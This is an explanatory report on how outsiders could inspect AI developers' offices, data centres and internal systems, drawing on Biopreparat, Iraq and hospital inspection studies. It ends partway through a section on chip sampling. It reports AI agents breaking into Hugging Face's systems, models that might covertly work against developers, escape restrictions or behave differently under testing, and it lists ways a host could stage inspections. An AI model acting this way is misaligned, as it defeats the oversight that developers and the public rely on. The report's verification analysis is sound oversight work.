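# Verification and Inspection of AI Developers' Facilities and Operations

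## What there is to check at an AI developer, and who checks it

In AI governance, an inspection is an outside party's examination of a site, system, records or staff to check whether a claim is true or a duty has been met. The company or state that receives the inspectors is the host. Governments have inspected nuclear plants and slaughterhouses for decades, but most of the practical experience inside AI companies dates from 2026, so much of the thinking on the subject is borrowed from arms control and other industries or consists of untried proposals. An inspection is worth having only if the inspector could tell a developer that was breaking the rules from one that was following them, and the way AI companies work makes this difficult.

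### Chips, offices and internal systems

The heavy computing happens in data centres, which are buildings or groups of buildings full of AI chips. The research organisation Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track 99 of them, and estimates that together they can draw more power than New York City does at its peak. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI and has roughly the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used for comparison.

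Often the developer owns none of this. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud partners own nearly all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and one of Anthropic's suppliers is SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that at Abilene, Texas, Crusoe built the site and Oracle owns the hardware that OpenAI uses. Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal* describes another Texas site where Nvidia holds the lease, the bitcoin mining company Hut 8 builds and runs the facility, and the cloud firm Lambda sells the computing to Anthropic. An inspector with Anthropic's full consent might still need permission from several other companies to enter.

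Google and Meta own their chips, but counting the chips would not show how many are used for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Their parent companies hold roughly a third of the world's AI computing capacity, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* points out that they divide it between frontier AI, cloud customers and other internal uses.

Researchers and engineers work in the offices, as do the managers who decide whether to release a model. Staff direct the distant chips through internal systems, which include code repositories, training data, monitoring tools and technical documents.

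Much of what matters to an inspector is in those systems, and this report uses four terms to describe it. A training run is the long computation that creates a model, in which the chips process vast amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers. Those numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saves at one point during training. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff, for example to write code or run experiments.

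Internal deployment deserves the most attention of these, because developers run their newest models only internally for the first weeks or months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) extends the term to models already on public sale when staff run them with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that internal deployment gives outsiders none of the signals that users and researchers can get from studying a released model.

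### Why a walk through the office reveals little

Suppose a company has promised not to begin a training run above a certain size, and an inspector visits its headquarters to check. The desks, screens and meeting rooms will look the same whether or not the company has kept its promise, because any forbidden run would be on rented machines hundreds of miles away. Staff could also pause the run before she arrives and resume it from the last checkpoint after she leaves, move it to another provider, or file it under the name of a permitted project.

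Visiting a data centre is of limited use for verification, because the size of the building and the type of chip inside don't show what the chips are computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues call computation fungible in *Verification for International AI Governance*, meaning that the same hardware can run a forbidden job or a harmless one. They add that workloads are very difficult to classify reliably even with substantial data on how the hardware is behaving, and even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

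How freely a developer could move a large training run is less settled. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* says companies can spread inference (the everyday use of a finished model) over many small sites, but training ever larger models takes thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. If so, there are few places where a developer could hide a large run. Harack and colleagues assume instead that a developer can split training across many data centres and lose little efficiency. They chose this pessimistic assumption so that any scheme they propose would work even if it were true. The assumption has some basis, since Google has already trained Gemini models across more than one data centre. If they are right, inspectors cannot check only the largest buildings.

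### What outsiders want to know

The simplest claims to state are about how many chips there are and what they run. A state might declare that no model on its territory took more than a fixed number of operations to train. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job of checking such a declaration in two. Inspectors must confirm that the declared uses of the chips are what the host says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have inspectors verify chip use continuously at declared sites. Where they could not rule out prohibited work, the host would have to switch the hardware off and let them confirm that it stayed off. This remedy is severe, but it is much easier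 to check that a chip has no power than to check what it is calculating.

Outsiders also want to know whether a company follows its own safety practices. For example, if it promised to finish testing a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, an auditor can compare its records with that promise. Baker and colleagues note that proving a developer obeyed a technical rule does not prove that the rule reduces the danger.

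Inspectors can also check how the model itself behaves during training or internal use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. Apollo will see training data, behaviours that OpenAI has flagged, and records of interventions, none of which are available to a customer with the finished product.

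The last kind of claim is about security. A developer may state that neither a foreign intelligence service nor a dishonest employee could steal its weights, and the people a theft would harm have reason to want evidence beyond that statement.

Many of these claims are that something did not happen, such as a secret run, a theft, or misbehaviour that staff failed to report. Harack and colleagues explain that a host can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but needs a great deal of evidence of various kinds to prove that it lacks one. It can give a credible account of what one team does and still have no good way to show that a second team does not exist. Inspectors in other fields handle this problem by starting from what the host has declared and then searching separately for omissions. Inspectors can also measure a finite resource, such as computation. If a site's chips can perform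 a known amount of computation in a month, and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of it, any hidden work at that site has to fit into the remaining 5 per cent. This method fails if the host has chips that inspectors never counted.

### Who the inspectors might be

Government bodies are one option for checking AI developers. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test models before release, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers have fixed problems these tests uncovered. There are no international inspectors for AI yet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes gradually introducing them, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks what countries report about their nuclear material by visiting plants and interviewing scientists.

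Private organisations do most of the outside checking. Some are nonprofits, such as METR, which tests what AI systems can do unaided and how they might escape control, and SecureBio, which tests their knowledge of biology. Commercial firms have begun to join them. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consultancy Accenture would work inside the company. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

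Most of these bodies started out testing models, which is a different job from inspecting the organisation that made them. A tester typically gives the model questions or scenarios and analyses its responses, which she can do from her own desk and usually has to do quickly. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the model Astra before its release, but received four. The standard SecureBio follows says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

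Good test results do not show whether staff are using a more capable version with the filters off, who can copy the weights, or whether managers overruled the safety team. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole company by one of its parts, since risk arises from software, hardware and management together, and a model can do harm without reaching a customer. They propose that auditors examine the organisation, and they grade the rigour of such audits on a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a system, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible and placed the best existing practice at AAL-1, which would mean that a company set on deceiving its auditors could have passed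 even the best audit then available.

### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal deployment at AI companies appeared to be absent. A year later, rules in California, New York and the European Union addressed reporting on internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) found that policymakers and the public were still poorly placed to measure the risks because they had little visibility into that use.

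Later events strengthened the argument. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other developers then disclosed misbehaving systems. California later sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general alleges the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. No outsider could have assessed that claim from the company's public products. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and six technology firms signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes outside assessment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but noted that it fell short of the access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

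### The price of access

One reason for the shortfall is that the access that makes a check convincing can also expose trade secrets, model weights or military information. This would be true even if every company were honest. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and it predates AI. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that what they learned about his security apparatus would help foreign powers attack him. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it was worried about its trade secrets. An army that depends on AI chips would likewise be reluctant to let a rival learn where they all are.

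Inspection conflicts only mildly with secrecy on the floor of a data centre. Harack and colleagues argue that an inspector who relies on her own eyes will learn the layout, hardware and cabling, but is very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive. However, she also cannot see what the chips are computing. To check what a model did in training, or whether a company kept its safety promises, she needs the code, the data, the internal records and sometimes the weights, which are what a competitor or spy would most like to have.

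So hosts reserve the right to withhold information. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research allows this on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Each of these grounds can be genuine, but a company with something to hide could cite them too, and an evaluator with no other way to check can't tell whether the reason given is the real one.

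## Escorted visits, and how a visit can be staged or made informative

In an escorted visit, the host's staff accompany the inspectors and control where they go and whom they meet. Inspectors can spend all day on such a visit and learn almost nothing about whether the host is breaking the rules, because a host that breaks them could have given the same tour. An inspection is staged if a violator would pass it as easily as a host that complies, even if nobody on the tour lies. Inspectors can use Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, to calculate how much a visit should change their minds.

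### What a clean visit is worth

Suppose that before a visit an inspector thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a company is complying. Expressed as odds, that is 4 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the odds she should hold afterwards:

posterior odds of compliance = prior odds × P(what she saw if the company complies) / P(what she saw if it violates)

Statisticians call the fraction on the right the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, a complier and a violator were equally likely to produce what she saw, so she should not change her belief.

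If 99 per cent of compliers and 95 per cent of violators would pass an escorted tour, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) For an inspector who starts out 80 per cent confident that the company is complying, a pass raises the odds from 4 to about 4.2 and her confidence to about 81 per cent. If she instead arrives by surprise and picks her own rooms and records, a few more compliers will fail because of innocent muddles, so 97 per cent pass, but only 40 per cent of violators do. The ratio is then about 2.4, and a pass raises the odds from 4 to 9.7 and her confidence to about 91 per cent.

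Failing the escorted tour would still count against the company, but even violators rarely fail. Only 5 per cent of them do, compared with 1 per cent of compliers, so a failure would lower her belief that the company is complying from 80 per cent to 44 per cent.

The calculation also shows a limit on what any visit can achieve. Suppose a quarter of violators would do the forbidden work at a site they have not declared. They would pass any inspection of the declared site, however thorough, so the likelihood ratio can't be higher than 1 / 0.25 = 4. Even a perfect visit could then raise the inspector's confidence that the host is complying from 80 per cent to at most 94 per cent.

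In practice nobody knows what share of violators would pass. Inspectors can get a rough idea by asking some colleagues to plan how a violator would get through the visit. If the plan would take little money or effort, a clean result is weak evidence of compliance.

### The visits to Biopreparat

The Soviet Union gave British and American inspectors a series of staged visits in 1991, and the inspectors saw through much of the staging. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a research institute in Leningrad, had defected to Britain in late 1989 and described a large Soviet programme to develop biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention had banned in the 1970s. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation the Soviet government had set up in 1973 as a civilian cover. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) describes the visits in detail.

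In 1990, under diplomatic pressure, Mikhail Gorbachev invited the two governments to visit. Officials then spent months negotiating the number of sites, the length of each visit, the size of the team, the recording equipment and the vaccinations. They also agreed on which institutes the team would see. Kelly writes that the negotiations gave the Soviet authorities time to "clean up" and to invent cover stories.

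The team visited four institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, the hosts kept them out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing aerosols (clouds of fine particles, which is how a germ weapon would spread), on the pretext of quarantine. The hosts also resisted a close look at a chamber for testing explosive dispersal. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted doing smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them and could not properly explain why the virus was there. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts claimed that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and the milling machines were for grinding salt.

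The cover stories failed partly because the two governments had chosen institutes that Pasechnik knew well, so the inspectors had a good idea of what ought to be in each building. The explosion chambers were also hard to remove or explain, and the technicians at Koltsovo evidently hadn't learned the same story as their bosses. A milling machine alone is weak evidence because an honest laboratory might own one, but such a laboratory is much less likely to have an explosion chamber, unexplained smallpox and officials who contradict their own scientists.

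Even so, the inspectors missed a great deal. They had no time to investigate the main questions in detail and found it impossible to work with documents. The two sides argued over samples, though samples might not have settled the matter. The Spectator (1993) reported that the Leningrad institute worked with harmless vaccine strains because it was in the middle of a city. Swabs from its walls might therefore have shown nothing unusual for a vaccine laboratory.

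Russia also never let the British and American inspectors into its military sites. A presentation published by CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, lists five biological facilities run by the Soviet defence ministry, including institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk. The same presentation lists a Biopreparat base at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, and Kelly records that the parties never solved the problem of access to sites in other former Soviet republics.

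In September 1992, Britain, the United States and Russia tried to improve the procedure by agreeing to allow visits to any non-military biological site on 24 hours' notice. Kelly considers this effectively no notice, though transport problems sometimes stretched it to a weekend. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, the teams found signs of activity since 1975 that didn't fit a civilian purpose, such as large production lines in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons. The shorter notice may have helped, but a hardened factory couldn't have been removed over a weekend, and Russia had known for years that inspectors might come.

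Countries that complied sometimes had trouble proving it. When a Soviet team visited American sites in December 1991, they saw derelict bunkers and old weapons-filling lines from a programme that had ended in 1969, and claimed that the United States was keeping the capability in reserve. Old ruins look much the same whether or not their owner means to use them again, so the visit did little to settle the argument. But in 1994, when the Russians visited Evans Medical in Liverpool, which they suspected of making anthrax, the company had no difficulty giving them the access they asked for and showing that it had never done any prohibited work.

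### What the host controls, and how to take it away

A host can stage a visit by controlling the date, the route, the people, the samples, the records or the equipment. Each of these has some equivalent at an AI company. The AI examples that follow are possibilities, and no company is known to have done any of them.

A host that knows the date of a visit can change its operations before inspectors arrive. An AI company could pause a forbidden training run, restore the safety filters on a model that staff had been using without them, or cut the permissions of an AI agent that had been working unsupervised.

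The remedy is to give the host less notice than it needs to hide what the inspectors are looking for. Emptying a hall of AI chips would take days or weeks, so a day's notice might be short enough, and treaties usually set notice periods in hours or days. But an engineer can change a permission setting in seconds, before any inspector could enter the building. For anything that staff can switch off from a keyboard, a surprise visit only helps if the inspectors can also check what was happening the week before.

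The Soviet hosts used quarantine to keep inspectors out of rooms, and later the Russians used the legal definition of a site to limit where they could go. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, other organisations of concern shared the location, but the inspectors could not fully explore the buildings next door because they counted as separate sites. Russia offered access to neighbouring sites only if the inspectors gave up other visits.

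This trick would work well in the AI industry because developers rent much of their computing from other companies. A host could truthfully say that the next hall belongs to another customer, or that a subsidiary runs the project on the fourth floor. Inspectors can guard against this by defining the site by what people do there rather than by who holds the lease. For example, an agreement might cover every system on which the company's staff can train or run its models, whoever owns the hardware. The inspectors should then choose for themselves, after they arrive, which rooms and systems to inspect.

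The host will still refuse sometimes, often for good reason. Under managed access, it may cover or withhold a secret if it satisfies the inspectors in some other way. If it offers no alternative, the refusal is evidence of a violation, though not proof, and inspectors can weigh it using Bayes' rule. Suppose 20 per cent of compliant hosts would refuse to open a particular system, compared with 60 per cent of violators. An inspector who was 80 per cent confident that the host was complying should then lower her confidence to 57 per cent after a refusal.

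An inquiry can achieve little with the wrong people on it, as happened when a Russian commission investigated the Leningrad institute in November 1992. Britain and the United States had been invited only to observe, but Kelly reports that their observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian academics on the commission watched. The commission concluded that nothing improper was going on, and the observers were deeply frustrated by how superficial the inquiry had been.

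An AI company could arrange for inspectors to meet only its most presentable managers. It could also send them honest staff who don't know the relevant facts, such as a safety team that has never heard of another team's project. Inspectors can counter this by picking names from a full staff list, including the junior engineers who run the systems, and asking several people the same questions separately. Whether a company minder sits in on the interviews also matters a great deal.

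If the host chooses which samples inspectors examine, it will choose ones that make it look good. If inspectors ask a company for examples of how it handles misbehaving models, for instance, it could hand over fifty favorable incident reports and not mention the others.

Inspectors do far better with a small sample they choose themselves. Suppose a company has falsified 5 per cent of its incident reports, and an inspector picks 60 at random from the full list. The chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 5 per cent, so she has about a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one fake, though she still has to recognise it. The same logic applies to sampling chips in a data centre. But the company keeps the list, and the method only works if that list is complete.

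A company can alter its documents more easily than its buildings. It could rewrite its logs the night before a visit, and the inspector would have nothing to compare them with.

A cryptographic hash makes that much harder. It is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, known as the file's fingerprint. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint or to reconstruct a file from its fingerprint.

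Suppose that each night a company calculates a fingerprint of that day's logs and sends it to the inspecting body. The fingerprint doesn't reveal what the logs contain. Six months later, an inspector asks to see the logs for 3 March, calculates their fingerprint and compares it with the one the company sent. If the two differ, someone has changed the logs. The company can also arrange its fingerprints in a tree, with each one calculated from those below it, so that a single fingerprint at the top covers millions of entries. It can then show an inspector one entry and prove that it belonged to the original log without revealing the others.

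A matching fingerprint proves that the file hasn't changed, but not that it was true or complete to begin with. A dishonest company could falsify its logs when it writes them, or leave out a training run. But it would have to do so before it knew which days the inspectors would ask about, and the false logs would have to agree with the electricity bills, the staff's messages and everything else the inspectors might look at later.

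In Leningrad, the hosts left the equipment in place and lied about its purpose. An AI company could deceive an inspector more subtly by supplying the tools she uses to inspect. It might give her a company laptop with a monitoring dashboard that leaves out certain projects, or have her test a model that it says its staff are using when they are actually using another version.

She can check the dashboard by running her own searches on the underlying data. She can also ask for fingerprints of the model's weights and check that the version she tested matches the one in service. The model could still behave differently when it detects a test, even if the company is honest.

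Inspectors have two further remedies that work against every kind of staging. One is to repeat the visit. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, a second clean surprise visit would raise an inspector's belief that the company is complying from 91 per cent to 96. This assumes that the visits are independent, so that a violator who escaped detection once is no more likely to escape it again. Escorted tours are far from independent, because a company that has worked out how to stage one can do so again every month. The tenth clean tour therefore adds almost nothing to the first.

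The other remedy is to compare what the host says with something it did not produce. In Iraq, inspectors needed both.

### Concealment in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear work, and a new body, UNSCOM, handled the rest. They had far stronger powers than the inspectors in Russia, including the right to go anywhere at any time, but Iraq still hid things from them.

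In June 1991 a team of inspectors tried to enter a barracks at Abu Ghraib, where intelligence suggested that the Iraqi army was keeping nuclear equipment. Iraqi officers delayed them for three days, which was long enough to remove the equipment. On 28 June the team arrived unannounced at another military site, near Falluja. This time the Iraqis had only a few minutes to hide the equipment, and the inspectors photographed lorries driving away with parts of calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium, while Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July.

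The biological weapons stayed hidden for much longer. Iraq admitted to some military research in 1991 but denied having made any weapons. Inspectors visited its main production plant, Al Hakam, that year but did not identify it as a weapons plant. Iraq said it was for making animal feed, which uses fermenters that look much like those used to produce anthrax.

Sales records from foreign suppliers exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme. UNSCOM collected the records, which showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, in 1988. Iraq said it was for hospital laboratories, but they needed less than 200 kilograms a year, and about 17 tonnes had disappeared. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but still denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run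 the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents, and led the inspectors to a chicken farm where they found more than half a million pages of documents.

UNSCOM had spent four years inspecting Iraq, with better access than any AI evaluator is likely to get. It still needed suppliers' records to show that Iraq's official account was false, and it learned much of the rest only after a defection.

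Outsiders also made the opposite mistake about Iraq. In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed much of its stock without inspectors present and kept poor records of the destruction. It kept obstructing inspections for years, and many outsiders concluded that it still had large stocks of weapons. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led search found none. Obstruction is strong evidence of a violation only if those who comply rarely obstruct. Saddam had other reasons to obstruct, including his fear that inspectors would learn too much about his security services. A developer that deletes a dangerous model with no witness and no reliable record might similarly be suspected of still having it.

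### Does surprise actually help?

These few dramatic cases suggest that surprise is useful, but more systematic research in hospitals has found mixed results.

The best experiment comes from Denmark. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, randomly assigned 23 public hospitals to announced or unannounced inspections by teams of one doctor and one nurse. They gave every hospital a date for a meeting with management and let it assume that the inspectors would arrive two days before the meeting. The inspectors came when expected to the 11 announced hospitals and about three months early to the other 12.

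The inspectors checked 113 indicators in each department they visited, producing 16,202 ratings. The hospitals met the standard in 96.5 per cent of ratings on announced visits and 96.0 per cent on unannounced ones. The estimated difference of 0.6 percentage points was not statistically significant (P = 0.54), with a confidence interval from 2.5 points fewer passes on unannounced visits to 1.3 points more. The researchers had designed the trial around an expected gap of 5 points, which lies outside that interval. They also found no significant difference on the most important patient safety standards.

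This is good evidence that surprise made little difference in those hospitals. But Ehlers and colleagues point out that they had agreed not to publish individual results or let them affect any hospital's accreditation, so managers expecting a visit had no formal reason to prepare. If they did nothing, the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals. An AI company that risked losing the right to release a model would prepare for a visit, and pausing a computer program is easier than changing the habits of a whole hospital in a few weeks.

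Other evidence from hospitals is more favourable to surprise inspections. Ehlers and colleagues cite an earlier Australian pilot, which suggested that more organisations would miss the accreditation threshold if inspectors came at short notice. Australia ran another trial in 2017 and then made short-notice inspections compulsory for all its hospitals. Short notice can mean about 48 hours, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. The policy change shows that short-notice inspections are practical, but it doesn't show how many more problems inspectors find.

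The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them in unannounced, week-long visits. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared older patients admitted during those weeks with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. It covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Since neither the patients nor the hospitals chose the week, the comparison somewhat resembles an experiment.

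Patients admitted during an inspection were slightly less likely to die. Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03 per cent of those admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent in other weeks. The effect was largest in major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent. After adjusting for differences between patients, Barnett and colleagues put this fall at 0.38 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.74, so the true effect could be close to zero. They found no significant change in secondary outcomes such as infections, so it isn't clear what the staff were doing differently.

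These visits were unannounced, yet people still seem to have changed their behaviour as soon as they knew someone was watching. If the effect is real, a surprise visit shows an inspector what is happening when she walks in, but perhaps not what happens during the rest of the week. She should look first at whatever the staff could change most quickly, and rely on older records for everything else.

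Drug factories are a closer match for a company with something to hide. From 2014 to 2015, the US Food and Drug Administration ran a pilot in India in which its inspectors gave factories little or no notice, where previously they had often given weeks. The journalist Katherine Eban reports in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of inspections ending in the agency's most serious finding rose by almost 60 per cent. The rise is what one would expect if factories had been staging their inspections, and they had a strong reason to, since they could lose the American market after a bad result. But this was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, and the agency was already worried about Indian manufacturers, so its inspectors may have been picking worse factories or looking harder.

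Together, the studies suggest that surprise matters most when the host has a lot to lose and can hide the problem quickly. Both would be true of an AI company secretly running a forbidden model. No one has yet run a comparable experiment on AI developers.

### How often inspectors need to come

Inspection can also deter violations if the host expects to be caught. A simple model gives a rough idea of how often inspectors would have to visit. Let p be the chance of an inspection, d the chance that an inspection detects a violation, b the host's gain from an undetected violation, and c its loss if caught.

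A host that cheats gets caught with probability pd. It loses c in that case, and otherwise it gains b. Its expected gain from cheating is therefore

(1 − pd) × b − pd × c

If the host gets nothing extra for complying, cheating is a bad bet whenever this is less than zero. Rearranging gives the condition for deterrence:

p > b / (d(b + c))

For example, suppose the penalty is nine times the gain (b = 1, c = 9) and an inspection detects half of all violations (d = 0.5). Then p must exceed 1 / (0.5 × 10), or 20 per cent. An inspector who visited one company in four each year, chosen at random, would deter a violation that took a year to produce its gain.

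Inspections can be less frequent if they catch more violators. The surprise visit in the earlier example catches 60 per cent of violators, so with the same penalty a 17 per cent chance of a visit would be enough. The escorted tour catches only 5 per cent, so the required probability is 200 per cent, and companies would still expect to gain from cheating even if every one of them were certain to receive a tour. To rely on such tours, a government would have to raise the penalty to more than 19 times the gain.

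The formula leaves out the chance that a compliant company fails an inspection. Complying becomes less attractive if an honest mistake can bring the same penalty as cheating. If 3 per cent of compliant companies would fail an inspection and lose c, the required chance of an inspection in the main example rises from 20 per cent to about 21. An inspector who often accused innocent companies would weaken the deterrent much more.

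More seriously, the model treats b as a fixed amount that a penalty can outweigh. A company or state that believes it is racing towards a decisive lead in AI might value that lead more than any fine, or expect to be too powerful to punish by the time anyone finds out. The penalty also has to be believable. In the Biopreparat case, Britain and the United States found evidence of serious violations, but Kelly notes that the turmoil in Moscow limited how hard they could push. If a host expects nothing to happen when it is caught, c is close to zero and the formula gives about b / (d × b), or 1 / d. That can never be less than 1, so no number of inspections would deter the host.

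The value of d also depends on how the host responds to inspections. A host that expects visits will put more effort into hiding, so d will fall as inspectors become predictable. People within a company also have different incentives. A manager might gain a promotion from cutting corners while the shareholders pay the fine. Some of the worst events, such as a model escaping its restrictions without the staff noticing, might not involve a decision to cheat. Penalties can encourage the company to watch its models more carefully, but they have no direct effect on the models.

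### Why access is not evidence

AI companies have begun to promise outsiders much more access than before. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that such commitments lead to useful results, and Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

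Brookings' title distinguishes access from evidence, and the distinction applies to visits. Access describes what an evaluator was allowed to do, while evidence depends on whether a violator would have looked any different to her. An evaluator could have a desk, a company laptop and six months in the building, and still see only what a violator would be willing to show her. Another might learn much more in one afternoon with a complete set of logs that the company could not have altered.

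Testing a finished model is one example. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that until recently outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. It argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Suppose one company had a serious incident while training a model and then fixed the fault, and another never had one. Their final models might pass the same tests. The evaluator would have real access to the model, but her likelihood ratio on whether there had been an incident during training would be about 1. The tests could still help her find out other things, such as whether the released model helps people make weapons.

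Apollo Research hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in concluding that companies need such evaluators, but its point about timing still holds. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) agree in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often have limited model access, information and time, which can make evaluations less rigorous and reduce confidence in them.

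Readers of an evaluation need to know the conditions it took place under. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for strong protections against interference by the company and for evaluators to be open about their methods, their findings and the nature of their access. Unless evaluators describe their access, readers can't estimate how easily a violator would have passed. It would help to know how much notice the company had, who chose the records, which requests the company refused and what it offered instead. "We found no evidence of a violation" could describe either of the visits at the start of this section, but the escorted tour raised the inspector's belief by less than one percentage point and the surprise visit by more than ten.

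Outsiders learned that AI models had broken into other organisations' systems in 2026 largely because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed it. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies for this, but writes that nobody outside them could discover or verify what had happened. If a fourth company had kept quiet about a similar incident, the public could not have distinguished it from a company that had no incidents.

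## Inspecting a data centre

A data centre is easier to inspect than an office because it is full of expensive objects that inspectors can count. The host declares how many AI chips it has and where they are, and inspectors visit to check. They can then monitor the chips between visits, but finding out what the chips compute is much harder.

No treaty yet provides for inspections of AI data centres, so the procedure below combines published proposals, many of which borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The closest real cases are visits by American officials to check on exported chips. Prosecutors say smugglers fooled at least one of those officials with fake servers.

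### The declaration and the building

An inspection starts from a list of what the facility holds. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI equivalents of 24 of the IAEA's tools. One is the physical inventory listing, which itemises a nuclear plant's material by type, quantity, form and location. A data centre would give the inspecting body a similar list, in confidence, of its chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. The list should also give each chip's serial number, rack and slot, so that an inspector can choose any chip on it and find it.

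The obvious way to falsify a declaration is to leave chips off it, but a host can also claim chips it doesn't have. Inspectors can sometimes detect this without visiting the site by comparing the declared chips with the building's power supply. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, so a host's claim to run that many in a building with a 50-megawatt supply can't be correct.

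American officials think Nvidia should have noticed this kind of mismatch. A Bangkok company called OBON bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia's chips, supposedly for use in Thailand. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, officials say OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data centre space needed to house them. Nvidia replies that a startup's growth plan is not a red flag. That is a fair point about a new company, but an inspector could have asked to see the data centre.

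Once inspectors have the list, they compare the building with its plans. The IAEA calls this design information verification, and inspectors should ideally begin it during construction, because a hidden pipe is much easier to see before concrete covers it. In a data centre, inspectors would start with drawings of the halls, power lines, cooling and cable routes, and look for rooms or connections that the drawings omit. This would give them a map of where chips could be and how data gets in and out. The cooling system also roughly limits the number of chips, since it can only remove so much heat.

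A host could defeat this check by altering the building later, so inspectors need to repeat it. The host could also put the forbidden chips in another building, which inspectors would have to find by other means, such as satellite images.

Scher and Thiergart suggest housing AI chips in their own buildings, away from ordinary computers and military facilities. If a site mixes AI chips with other power-hungry machines, its electricity use is a poor guide to how many AI chips it holds. Keeping inspectors away from military bases would also make governments less nervous about letting them in.

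### How many chips to count

A large data centre has too many chips to examine one by one, so inspectors would take a sample. Suppose a site should have N chips, and r of them are missing or fake. An inspector picks n entries at random from the list of N chips and looks for each one. Assume for now that she always recognises a fake.

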